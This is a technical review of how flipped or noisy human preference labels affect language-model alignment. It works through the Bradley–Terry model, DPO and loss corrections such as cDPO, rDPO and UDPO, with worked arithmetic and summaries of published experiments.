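# Correcting the loss or cleaning the data: defences against noisy human preferences and their need for clean labels

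## Noisy preference labels and how they mislead training

A language model usually learns first to predict text and then to imitate good answers. A further stage, preference alignment, trains it on preference pairs to shift it towards the answers that people like better. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers. An annotator, who may be a paid worker, an ordinary user or another language model, marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. Some pairs are marked the wrong way round. Such a pair is called a noisy preference, and training on it pushes the model towards the worse answer.

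Researchers have proposed two broad kinds of remedy for noisy preference labels. One changes the training loss so that wrong labels do less harm, and the other finds the wrong labels and deals with them before the final training run. Many proposals also assume that someone can supply a small set of reliably labelled pairs. Evaluating these proposals requires understanding how a wrong label affects a model, which takes a little mathematics.

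### From a mark to a training loss

Most of this work starts from a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Under this model, someone who mildly prefers A will therefore sometimes pick B without making a mistake.

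The older route to alignment, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses this formula to train a reward model, which scores answers as people would. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all pairs, where y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. This widens the score gap in favour of whichever answer is labelled "chosen". Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

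Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did away with the separate reward model. They kept the goal of RLHF (high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model) and used the known form of its best solution. In that solution an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The prompt term is the same for both answers, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO) for a single pair:

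L = −log σ(u), with u = β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)].

In this formula, π(y|x) is the probability of answer y under the model in training, π₀(y|x) is its probability under the frozen starting model, and β is a positive constant that sets how strongly training discourages drift from the starting model. The implicit reward margin, u, is β times the difference between how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer and how much it has raised that of the rejected one. It starts at zero because the two models start out identical, and the loss falls as u rises.

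Reward accuracy, a common metric, is the share of test pairs on which the trained model or reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. For DPO, this means the margin u is above zero. The metric depends on the sign of the margin but not its size. It is also affected by errors in the test labels. If a fifth of those labels are flipped, a model that always ranks the better answer first scores only 80%.

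### Four defects that share a name

In this literature, "noise" covers at least four different defects. The simplest is a slip, in which the annotator misreads, tires or clicks on the wrong side and records the label backwards. A correct label exists in this case, and flipping the recorded one restores it.

When two answers are nearly tied, there is hardly any clear preference for a corrected label to restore. In the study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs twice, three days apart, without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases (68%). Agreement was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, but 59% where they had called it slightly better, which is not far above chance. Differences in taste between people cannot explain these reversals, since each person was compared only with themselves.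 The sample is tiny, but near ties would produce this drop in agreement. About a quarter of the strong preferences also changed, which suggests that slips or changes of mind play a part too.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for human or methodological error. When annotators must draw on their own beliefs and experience, it treats their disagreement as signal worth recording and analysing. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), standard practice instead treats all disagreement as random variation around one fixed preference, and assumes that enough labels will average it out.

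Finally, both answers in a pair may be bad. The label can then be correct, because one answer is slightly less bad, but the pair is still poor training material. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) separate low-quality texts, which they call pointwise noise, from misranked pairs, which they call pairwise noise. In their example of film reviews, a review full of meaningless chatter is pointwise noise, and a poor review ranked above a good one is pairwise noise. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) instead sorts pairs into clean, flipped and tied. Its tied class includes pairs with two similarly good answers as well as pairs with two similarly bad ones, because neither kind should pull the model hard in any direction.

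Flipping a preference label helps only when the annotator chose the wrong answer by mistake. If the two answers are nearly tied, flipping gains nothing, and if annotators really disagree, it replaces one group's preference with another's. If both answers are bad but the label correctly identifies the better one, flipping makes the data worse by introducing an error.

### Where the flips fall

The flip rate, ε, is the probability that a correct label is reversed in the data. The simplest assumption is that flips are symmetric, meaning every pair has the same flip rate, whatever its content. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) make this assumption in *Provably Robust DPO*, with ε below one half. Most experiments that inject noise do much the same by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of pairs.

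Noise is content-dependent when the flip rate varies with the prompt, the answers or the annotator. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, consider a fixed rate unrealistic. In their model, the annotator first forms a true preference, as Bradley and Terry describe, and an outside disturbance then flips the label with a probability specific to that pair. They estimate this probability from the lengths of the answers, how predictable the text is to the model, and the implicit rewards. Long answers, for instance, take more effort to read and may lead to more errors.

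### What flips do to the ideal margin

Suppose that a share η of correct marks on some pair would favour answer A. For a clear-cut pair η is close to 1; for an exact tie it is 0.5; where three people in ten really do like B better it is 0.7. Now let each correct mark flip with probability ε. A recorded mark can favour A in two ways. Either a correct mark for A survived, which has probability (1 − ε)η, or a correct mark for B flipped, which has probability ε(1 − η). The observed share q in favour of A is the sum:

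q = (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η) = (1 − 2ε)η + ε.

In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) derive the same relation for symmetric flips, and Xu and colleagues use it with a separate ε for each pair.

Let u now be the margin in favour of A. Averaged over many marks on the same pair, the DPO loss is −q log σ(u) − (1 − q) log σ(−u). Its derivative with respect to u is σ(u) − q, so the minimum is where σ(u) = q, or u = log(q/(1 − q)). With clean marks, the minimum would be at u = log(η/(1 − η)). Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) state the shift in this form in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*.

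If η = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, then q = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74. Flipping one label in five therefore cuts the ideal margin by more than half, from log 9 ≈ 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05.

The table repeats the calculation for other flip rates. Its last column uses an error bound from Chowdhury and colleagues for a loss corrected with the true flip rate, ε. The bound grows as 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so keeping it constant requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as with clean labels.

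| Flip rate ε | Observed share q (η = 0.9) | Ideal DPO margin | Pairs needed for the same bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1× |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6× |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8× |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3× |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25× |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | no number suffices |

A stays ahead in every row of the table except the last. Subtracting ½ from both sides of the formula gives q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(η − ½), so q and η lie on the same side of ½ as long as ε is below ½. With unlimited data, a model trained on labels with 40% symmetric flips would therefore still rank every pair correctly, but its preferences would be much too weak.

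Content-dependent noise weakens this reassurance. A strong preference with η = 0.9 and a flip rate of 40% keeps a margin of 0.32, while a milder one with η = 0.7 and a flip rate of 5% keeps 0.75, so the model learns a larger margin for the weaker preference. Flips can also be more common in one direction, and Qu and colleagues allow for this with separate flip rates for correct marks in favour of A and in favour of B. For example, hurried annotators who favour longer answers might flip 40% of the correct marks for A, the shorter answer, and 5% of those for B. If η = 0.6, then q = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.38, so most marks favour B even though neither flip rate exceeds one half.

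### Finite data and memorised flips

The analysis so far assumes unlimited labels for every pair, but in practice most pairs have only one. For a single label, the loss −log σ(u) has no minimum and keeps falling as u grows. A large model can therefore lower its loss by fitting each label individually, including the flipped ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the expected loss on noisy data into a weighted mix of the loss against the true preference and the loss against the wrong one, where the weight on the wrong one is the error probability. When that probability is high, the wrong label dominates the gradient and the reward model memorises it.

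DPO's weighting of pairs can make this worse. It scales each pair's gradient by σ(−u), where u is the model's margin in favour of the chosen answer, so pairs that the model ranks against their label get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues wanted this weighting because a version without it could make the model degenerate. But suppose a model has learned a margin of 3 in favour of the better answer on every pair. A correctly labelled pair now has weight σ(−3), about 0.05, and a flipped pair has weight σ(3), about 0.95. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the flipped pairs together have five times the weight of all the correct ones. A model that cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart then lowers its margin on every pair, back to the ideal value for noisy data, while one that can may memorise the flipped pairs instead. Liang and colleagues call the weighting aggressive and warn that it may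 amplify noise.

High loss alone does not reliably identify flipped labels. If 30% of labels are flipped and true preferences split 60 to 40, a clean pair is sure to have a lower loss than a flipped one only once the model's predicted probabilities are within four percentage points of their optimum. Few models are that close halfway through training.

Wu and colleagues observed the harm from swapped preference labels in small experiments on film reviews with GPT-2-large, a language model from 2019. With 10% and 30% of the pairs swapped, DPO moved the model away from its starting point more slowly over one pass through the data. With 40% swapped, the reward was well below that of the run with clean labels, and lowering β did not close the gap. Lowering β did help when the problem was low-quality text in the earlier imitation stage, which is one practical reason to distinguish low-quality answers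 from swapped labels.

### How much noise real datasets contain

Published estimates of the share of preference labels that are noisy mostly fall between 20% and 40%. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected figures from earlier work, counting a preference as noisy when it differs from a ground truth such as the judgment of domain experts. The noise rates were 19 to 37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations; about 21 to 37% for reward models across several datasets; and 15 to just over 41% for language models acting as judges. Liang and colleagues also cite 20 to 40% for both human and machine annotators.

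Pan and colleagues got a far wider spread by running Cleanlab, a program that flags labels at odds with a classifier's predictions, over five public datasets:

| Dataset | Annotator | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 39.0% |
| SHP | people | 47.8% |

A flagged label may still be correct. The method scores answers one at a time, while preference labels are relative, so a good answer that lost to a better one can look mislabelled when scored alone. A flagged share near 48% more likely reflects how well the method fits the dataset than annotators getting half their judgments wrong.

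Other estimates start from how often annotators agree, and these need the most care. Agreement between people on preference tasks typically lies between 60 and 75%, according to *TaP* (2025), whose own annotators came close to 80% on 300 samples. The remaining disagreement is not necessarily noise. Two annotators who each flip 20% of their labels independently will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, so 32% disagreement would correspond to a flip rate of 20%. Two annotators who make no mistakes will also agree on 68% of pairs if they are drawn from a population that splits 80 to 20 on each pair. The two cases cannot be distinguished by agreement rate, and whether any amount of noisy data could distinguish them is a separate question. High agreement does not rule out error either. Language models in the *TaP* comparison agreed with one another on more than 90% of pairs, and a bias that they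 all share would raise that figure.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why annotators disagree. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, two datasets with several human judgments per pair. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted the causes, often more than one per pair. Answer length contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and underspecified prompts contributed to about a fifth in each. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24%, respectively. Some annotators missed these errors or minded them less than others did, so not all of these disagreements were labelling mistakes.

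If people split 60 to 40 on a pair of answers, a reward model should score the preferred answer only slightly higher, but a majority vote erases the split by recording a plain win. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favour one answer on such divided pairs about as strongly as on pairs where annotators agree, even when trained on every individual judgment.

### An early measurement of the damage

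The most quoted number in this field comes from a 2024 experiment by Gao and colleagues. They first trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the ground truth. A smaller language model (T5-Large, 770 million parameters) wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They labelled the better answer in each pair according to the reward model's scores, corrupted the labels at rates from 5 to 50%, and trained the small model on them with DPO. They then measured the win rate, or how often the reward model scored the trained model's answer above the untrained model's. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and producing helpful dialogue.

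Above 40% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Later papers, including those by Liang and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, repeat the 30-point figure without saying that it applies only in this range. Below 30% noise, the same increase lowered the win rate by less than ten points. The trained model still beat the untrained one more often than not at 45% noise, and training did harm only at 50%, when the labels were random. This pattern fits the table above, in which the ideal margin nears zero and the amount of data required rises steeply as noise approaches 50%.

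The experiment also shows that "noise" can mean different things. Gao and colleagues corrupted labels in three ways, using symmetric flips, random errors in the scores, and random draws of each label with a probability that depends on the score gap. At its standard setting, the third procedure is the Bradley–Terry model. By their calibration, it would make 20–25% of the summary labels and 25–30% of the dialogue labels "noisy", even though none are flipped in the sense of ε. Some of the noise that papers report in real datasets may be this harmless kind.

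At equal noise rates, the three procedures did about equal harm. None of them systematically favoured, say, longer answers, so the experiment did not test directional flips. It also used the same reward model to supply the true preferences and to judge the outcome, so it measured damage in a simulation, and the models it trained were small by later standards. The results are still a good guide to the shape of the curve, but less so to the number of points a current model would lose.

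Defences against flipped preference labels are either loss-based or data-based. A loss-based defence keeps the data and corrects or reweights the training loss. A data-based defence removes pairs or reverses their labels before the final training run. Either may use a clean validation set, a small set of preference pairs whose labels its users assume are correct.

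## Correcting the loss when the flip rate is known

Symmetric flips pull every preference towards 50% by a predictable amount. If a share η of correct labels favours answer A and the flip rate is ε, the share of recorded labels favouring A is q = (1 − 2ε)η + ε. Anyone who knows ε can therefore solve for η. Loss correction uses this relationship during training, so that noisy labels lead to the model that clean labels would have produced. The main example is robust DPO (rDPO), from Chowdhury and colleagues. An earlier method, conservative DPO (cDPO), also uses the flip rate, but with nearly the opposite effect.

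### Two losses from the same ingredients

Let ℓ(u) = −log σ(u) be the DPO loss on a pair whose margin in favour of the recorded choice is u. If the label were reversed, the loss would be ℓ(−u). Both methods combine these two losses.

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed cDPO in a 2023 note. Its loss is a weighted average:

L_cDPO = (1 − ε) ℓ(u) + ε ℓ(−u).

This is label smoothing, a standard classification technique that treats the recorded label as probably right instead of certainly right. Unlike the DPO loss, the cDPO loss on a single label has a minimum, at σ(u) = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, training stops widening the margin once the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 80%.

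In rDPO, the second term has a minus sign and the whole expression is rescaled:

L_rDPO = [(1 − ε) ℓ(u) − ε ℓ(−u)] / (1 − 2ε).

The formula comes from *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013), which studied ordinary two-class classification. The paper showed that a suitable combination of the loss on the recorded label and the loss on its opposite equals, on average, the loss on the true label.

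For preference pairs, the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss on the correct label. Let u be the margin in favour of the correct choice. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct, and the corrected loss is [(1 − ε)ℓ(u) − εℓ(−u)] / (1 − 2ε). With probability ε the label is flipped, which swaps u and −u, and the corrected loss is [(1 − ε)ℓ(−u) − εℓ(u)] / (1 − 2ε). In the probability-weighted average of the two, the ℓ(−u) terms cancel because −ε(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε) = 0. The coefficient of ℓ(u) in the numerator is (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, which the denominator cancels, leaving ℓ(u).

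Suppose that ε = 0.2 and the model gives the correct order a probability of 0.8. The clean loss is −log 0.8 = 0.223.

| Loss | Label correct | Label flipped | Average with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.500 |
| cDPO | 0.500 | 1.332 | 0.667 |
| rDPO | −0.239 | 2.07 | 0.223 |

The two rDPO values average to the clean loss, but neither is close to it, and one is negative, which an ordinary DPO loss can never be.

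### Where each loss has its minimum

With many labels on the same pair, the DPO loss is lowest when the model's preference probability equals the recorded share q, which is 0.74 for a true preference of η = 0.9 and a flip rate of ε = 0.2. The rDPO loss is lowest at (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) = 0.54/0.6 = 0.9, the true preference. The cDPO loss is lowest at (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q) = 0.644, which is further from the true preference than DPO's 0.74.

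cDPO lowers the ideal margin from DPO's 1.05 to 0.59 because it applies the noise formula a second time. The flips have already multiplied the preference probability's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε, and cDPO's smoothing multiplies it by the same factor again.

This makes cDPO a poor correction for noise, but it may still reduce the harm when a large model memorises individual labels, because the cap at 1 − ε limits how far training can push the margin on a flipped one. The cap also applies to correct labels, so it makes the model less confident in general.

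### The gradient weights

The logistic loss satisfies ℓ(−u) = ℓ(u) + u, which lets both methods be written as DPO plus a straight line:

L_cDPO = ℓ(u) + εu, and L_rDPO = ℓ(u) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)]u.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that cDPO subtracts ε from DPO's gradient weight, σ(−u), while rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to it. The added term is 1/3 at ε = 0.2 and 2 at ε = 0.4, twice DPO's maximum weight.

The table below uses the earlier example of a model with a margin of 3 in favour of the better answer on every pair, where each pair has a clear best answer and 20% of the labels are flipped. The last column gives the average push towards the better answer, counting flipped labels as a push the other way.

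| Loss | Weight, correct label | Weight, flipped label | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no flips | 0.05 | – | +0.05 |
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| cDPO | −0.15 | 0.75 | −0.27 |
| rDPO | 0.38 | 1.29 | +0.05 |

Once the margin has passed the cap, cDPO pulls it down even when the labels are correct, whereas rDPO's average push on the margin is exactly what clean labels would give.

A robust loss gives a flipped label more weight than DPO does, because it adds the same constant to the weight of every label, whether correct or flipped. Correct labels are more numerous, so their added weight outweighs that of the flipped ones. The correction therefore happens only in the sum over many pairs and does not make any individual wrong label less harmful.

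This cancellation depends on the model treating similar pairs alike. If a model is large enough to fit each label individually, a flipped label has nothing to cancel against. As the model memorises a flipped pair, the DPO weight on that pair approaches zero, but the rDPO weight never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε). The rDPO loss on a single label also has no lower limit. In principle, rDPO can therefore make memorisation worse, and it needs something else, such as a short training run, to prevent it.

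Chowdhury and colleagues extend the same construction to reward models, to the squared loss of a DPO variant called IPO, and to the hinge loss of another called SLiC. Natarajan and colleagues show that the corrected loss stays convex when the original has the same curvature for both labels, as the logistic and squared losses do, but the corrected hinge loss is not convex in general. Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, extend the idea to a form of DPO in which annotators score segments of each answer. They model errors in those scores differently, as a small random shift that narrows the gap between the two answers.

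### The guarantee and its price

An unbiased loss can still be very noisy. In the worked example, rDPO returns −0.239 four times in five and 2.07 otherwise, although the quantity it estimates is 0.223. In general, the flips cause a standard deviation of |u|√(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.67|u| at ε = 0.2 and 2.4|u| at ε = 0.4. This noise can only be averaged out with more data.

Chowdhury and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. For n pairs and a model with d trainable parameters, the error in the learned parameters is at most of the order of

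1/(γβ(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n),

where γ is a positive constant that gets smaller as β and the range of possible scores grow. The shortfall in reward compared with the best policy is of the same order, apart from a constant that reflects how well the training answers cover the possibilities. Setting ε = 0 gives a bound for ordinary DPO on clean labels, which the authors describe as the first of its kind. The factor 1/(1 − 2ε) is the source of the data costs given earlier, such as 25 times as many pairs at ε = 0.4. Those figures compare two upper bounds, so they are a guide to how costs grow and not a measurement of how much data a real run would need.

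The theorem depends on a long list of assumptions:

- Every label flips independently with the same probability, which is below one half and known in advance.
- True preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and some setting of the model's parameters reproduces them exactly.
- The parameters are bounded, and so are the model's scores, their gradients and their curvature.
- For the result about reward, the policy is log-linear. This amounts to training only the last layer of a language model on top of fixed features.
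- The starting model's answers vary in every direction of that feature space, and rewards are bounded.

The log-linear assumption is the furthest from practice. The paper also gives a version of the parameter bound for neural networks, but it has an extra term that does not vanish however much data is available. The guarantee therefore explains why the correction should work, but it does not cover a language model whose layers are all being trained.

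### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Let ε̂ be the flip rate that the user puts into the rDPO loss. The loss has its minimum at (q − ε̂)/(1 − 2ε̂), which equals η only if ε̂ is the true flip rate. If η = 0.9 and the true flip rate is 0.3, the recorded share q is 0.66. The table shows the results for different values of ε̂ in this case.

| Assumed flip rate | Preference at the minimum | Ideal margin |
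|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 (correct) | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | no finite minimum |

An estimate of the flip rate that is too low still improves on DPO. But an estimate of 0.4 implies a preference of 130%, which is impossible. The average loss then falls without limit as the margin grows, so training keeps increasing the margin for as long as it runs.

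There is very little room to overestimate the flip rate. The loss has a finite minimum only if the assumed rate is below the share of recorded labels that oppose the majority, here 34%, which is four percentage points above the true rate. In general this gap is (1 − 2ε)(1 − η), so it shrinks as the noise rises and as the preference becomes clearer. When a pair has a single right answer (η = 1), the gap is zero, but clean labels would also make the margin grow without limit. The damage from an overestimate therefore falls on pairs where people's views are divided, because the model becomes certain about them.

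With symmetric flips and unlimited data, even a bad estimate ε̂ of the flip rate changes how strong the preferences are but not which answer ranks higher, as long as ε̂ and the true rate ε are both below one half. The minimum differs from one half by (1 − 2ε)(η − ½)/(1 − 2ε̂), so it falls on the same side of one half as η.

When noise depends on content, a single flip rate is wrong for most pairs. If half the pairs are easy to judge, with a 5% flip rate, and half are hard, with 40%, a correction based on the true average will use 22.5% for all of them. With η = 0.9 on every pair, this correction is too weak for the hard pairs, where the rDPO minimum is at 0.65, and too strong for the easy pairs, which have no finite minimum because the formula gives 1.15.

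Directional flips are worse. In the earlier example, hurried annotators flipped 40% of the correct labels for A and 5% of those for B, so the recorded share for A was 38% when the true share was 60%. Using the average flip rate of 26%, rDPO puts the preference for A at (0.38 − 0.26)/0.48 = 0.25. Plain DPO would have preferred B, the wrong answer, at 62%. The correction raises that to 75%, because it moves the recorded share further from 50% in whichever direction it already leans.

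Natarajan and colleagues had already dealt with this case in ordinary classification by allowing a separate flip rate for each class. If α is the flip rate of correct labels for A and b that of correct labels for B, the true share is η = (q − b)/(1 − α − b). In the example, this gives 0.33/0.55 = 0.6, the correct share. They also derive the threshold for an uncorrected classifier, which with these two rates would pick A only if more than 82% of correct labels favoured it. Using the two-rate formula on preference pairs would require knowing which feature of the answers drives the flips and estimating two rates instead of one.

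### Tests on film reviews and dialogue

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on a task where they controlled the noise. GPT-2-large had to continue the opening of an IMDb film review with positive-sounding text. It wrote four continuations for each opening, which make six pairs, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, which left 10,000 pairs for training and 2,000 for evaluation. They then flipped labels with 40% probability.

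After 1,000 training steps, DPO on clean labels reached a mean reward of 0.99. On noisy labels, DPO reached 0.88, cDPO 0.83, IPO 0.82 and SLiC 0.90, while rDPO matched the clean result at 0.99. The noisy DPO run was unstable, with a reward of 0.72 at step 400. In another test, the researchers trained reward models on noisy labels and then used them for reinforcement learning. The standard loss led to a reward of 0.78, the conservative loss to 0.87 and the robust loss to 0.94, compared with 0.99 with clean labels.

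The arithmetic above explains much of this. Each pair has one right answer according to the classifier, so η = 1. At ε = 0.4, the ideal preference is 60% for DPO, and rDPO restores it to 100%. For cDPO it is only 52%, which barely moves the model from its starting point. It is less clear why the conservative loss helped the reward model when it hurt DPO. Reinforcement learning may depend more on the order of the scores than on their size, so a smaller margin would do less harm there.

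This experiment is close to the best case for rDPO. The flips were symmetric, the researchers knew the rate, and removing close pairs left only clear preferences. The reported spreads measure variation between generated reviews, and don't show how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training.

The second test used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with no added flips. The researchers measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen answer, and report the improvement over the starting model:

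| Model trained | Judge | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | Llama-2-13b-chat | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama-2-7b | GPT-4 | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

The advantage over DPO is real but modest by comparison with the film reviews, and again there are no repeated runs.

### How the rDPO authors chose the flip rate

Nobody knows the true flip rate of the dialogue dataset, so the researchers trained rDPO with ε set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, measured reward accuracy on part of the dataset's own test set, and kept 0.1 because it did best. They also used 0.1 for cDPO, without a separate search. Natarajan and colleagues had likewise assumed known rates in their proofs and tuned them by cross-validation in their experiments.

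The test labels come from the same collection process as the training labels, so this evaluation did not use a verified clean set. Symmetric errors in the test labels pull every model's accuracy towards 50% by the same factor, so the best model still ranks first if the test set is large enough. If the errors are biased in one direction, however, models that have learned the same bias get inflated scores.

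This procedure cannot measure the flip rate, because under symmetric noise all four candidate values lead to the same ideal ranking and hence the same ideal accuracy. Any differences in accuracy between them must come from finite data and training details, such as the size of the loss's gradients at a given learning rate. The chosen value of 0.1 is best read as the setting that trained well. It is well below the 20 to 40% that papers in this field usually quote, and the search gives no reason to think it is the dataset's actual flip rate. Measuring that rate requires other information, such as a sample of clean labels.

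Users of standard software face the same choice. TRL, an open-source training library, implements both cDPO and rDPO, and users set the flip rate through a parameter called "label smoothing". According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the default is zero, which makes both methods identical to DPO. The newer *DPO Trainer* page still lists the robust loss, with any rate of at least zero and below one half allowed.

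### A correction that limits the pull of each label

A 2026 proposal uses the flip rate differently. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive a loss for reward models, called URM, and one for DPO, called UDPO. Both have the same form:

L = −log[(e^u + a)/(e^u + 1)], where a = ε/(1 − ε).

Apart from a constant, this equals −log[(1 − ε)σ(u) + εσ(−u)]. The expression in brackets is the probability that the recorded label would come out as it did, allowing for a possible flip. Chowdhury and colleagues had written down this very loss and passed over it as biased, because its average over flips differs from the clean DPO loss. But a loss can have the wrong value everywhere and still be lowest in the right place. This one has its minimum where (1 − 2ε)σ(u) + ε = q, so σ(u) = η. With the correct flip rate, UDPO and rDPO lead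 to the same ideal preference. (The cDPO loss is an upper bound on this one, and minimising the bound leads somewhere else.)

UDPO and rDPO differ in how they treat individual labels. The UDPO weight is small when the model strongly agrees or strongly disagrees with a label. At ε = 0.2 it peaks when the model gives the label a probability of one third. For the model with a margin of 3, a correct label has weight 0.04 and a flipped one 0.12, compared with 0.38 and 1.29 under rDPO. A flipped label therefore does little harm under UDPO if the model already strongly disagrees with it. But a correct label has equally little influence if the model is confidently wrong about the pair.

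Wang and colleagues criticise rDPO for needing a precise noise rate, but their own loss also contains this rate, and they do not measure it either. At each noise level, they tune a over 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which correspond to flip rates of 29%, 37.5% and 44%. For cDPO and rDPO, they search over rates of 10%, 20% and 40%. They describe a test set of 1,000 examples per dataset but mention no separate validation set for these searches. For practical use, they recommend a = 0.8, with the loss rescaled so that its largest gradient weight is 1.

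They justify such a high default with a proof that the loss still leads to the correct preference if the assumed noise rate is at least as high as the true one. The proof assumes that the true preference is 100% on every pair, so the correct margin is infinite and no overestimate can overshoot it. The result does not hold where people disagree. Setting a = 0.8 on data without any flips turns every preference stronger than about 56 to 44 into certainty. The better answer still ranks first and the loss levels off, so an overestimate is safer here than under rDPO, where the loss falls without limit. But it still erases the difference between a mild preference and a strong one.

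The experiments compare each trained model with its starting model, using GPT-5 as the judge. They cover a dialogue dataset and a summarisation dataset, each with 0, 20 and 40% added flips. The average win rates over these six conditions were:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.4% | 65.9% |
| cDPO | 70.7% | 63.6% |
| IPO | 81.8% | 72.0% |
| rDPO | 84.7% | 74.5% |
| UDPO | 85.9% | 79.4% |

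This supports rDPO on newer models than those in its original paper, and is consistent with that paper's finding that cDPO does not help. UDPO leads slightly on one model and more clearly on the other. In a human evaluation of Qwen-3-1.7B on 100 dialogue prompts, with 40% added flips, UDPO also did better than DPO, by 67.6% to 62.6%.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from correcting noise. On summarisation with no added flips, Llama-3.2-3B scored 72.2% with DPO, 85.9% with rDPO and 86.5% with IPO, which does not use a flip rate. All these runs made three passes over the data, enough for plain DPO to overfit, and a different loss can reduce overfitting whether or not the labels are wrong.

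The unbiased correction helped reward models much less. With Llama-3.2-3B, the robust loss averaged 75.7%, the standard loss 75.5% and URM 79.4%. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the robust loss raised the win rate from 54.3% to 63.9% with Qwen-3-8B but lowered it from 68.9% to 63.6% with Llama-3.1-8B. URM beat the standard loss in both cases. A loss that keeps adjusting the model to labels it already fits could produce such uneven results over three training passes, though the experiments do not isolate the cause.

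Wang and colleagues also tested content-dependent noise, flipping labels more often when a reward model gave the two answers similar scores. At an average flip rate of 40%, the win rate was 56.4% for DPO, 63.7% for rDPO and 68.0% for UDPO, so assuming a single flip rate still worked much better than making no correction. The flips were concentrated on hard pairs but did not favour one kind of answer, so the test does not cover directional noise, where a single-rate correction can strengthen the wrong preference.

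## Discounting or correcting suspicious pairs during training

rDPO needs a flip rate and applies the same correction to every pair. Several newer methods ask for no such figure and judge each pair by the model in training. They treat a label as suspect when σ(u), the model's preference probability for the chosen answer, is close to zero. Some of them limit how hard a suspect pair can pull on the model. Others sort the pairs as training proceeds, and drop, discount or reverse the suspect ones.

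### Dr. DPO's sample weights

Dr. DPO, from Wu and colleagues, takes its name from distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares a model for the worst case among all datasets close to the one at hand. Normally the worst case puts extra weight on examples with a high loss, and with flipped labels those would often be the wrong ones. Dr. DPO does the opposite, although its authors keep the term "worst case". It looks for the nearby dataset that fits the model best, which leads to this loss:

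L = −β′ log [average of σ(u)^(1/β′) over all pairs].

Its gradient is the DPO gradient with each pair multiplied by a sample weight:

w = σ(u)^(1/β′) / [average of σ(u)^(1/β′)].

The constant β′ is separate from DPO's β. A very large β′ makes all the weights equal, which reduces the method to DPO, while a small one concentrates training on pairs whose labels match the model's current ranking.

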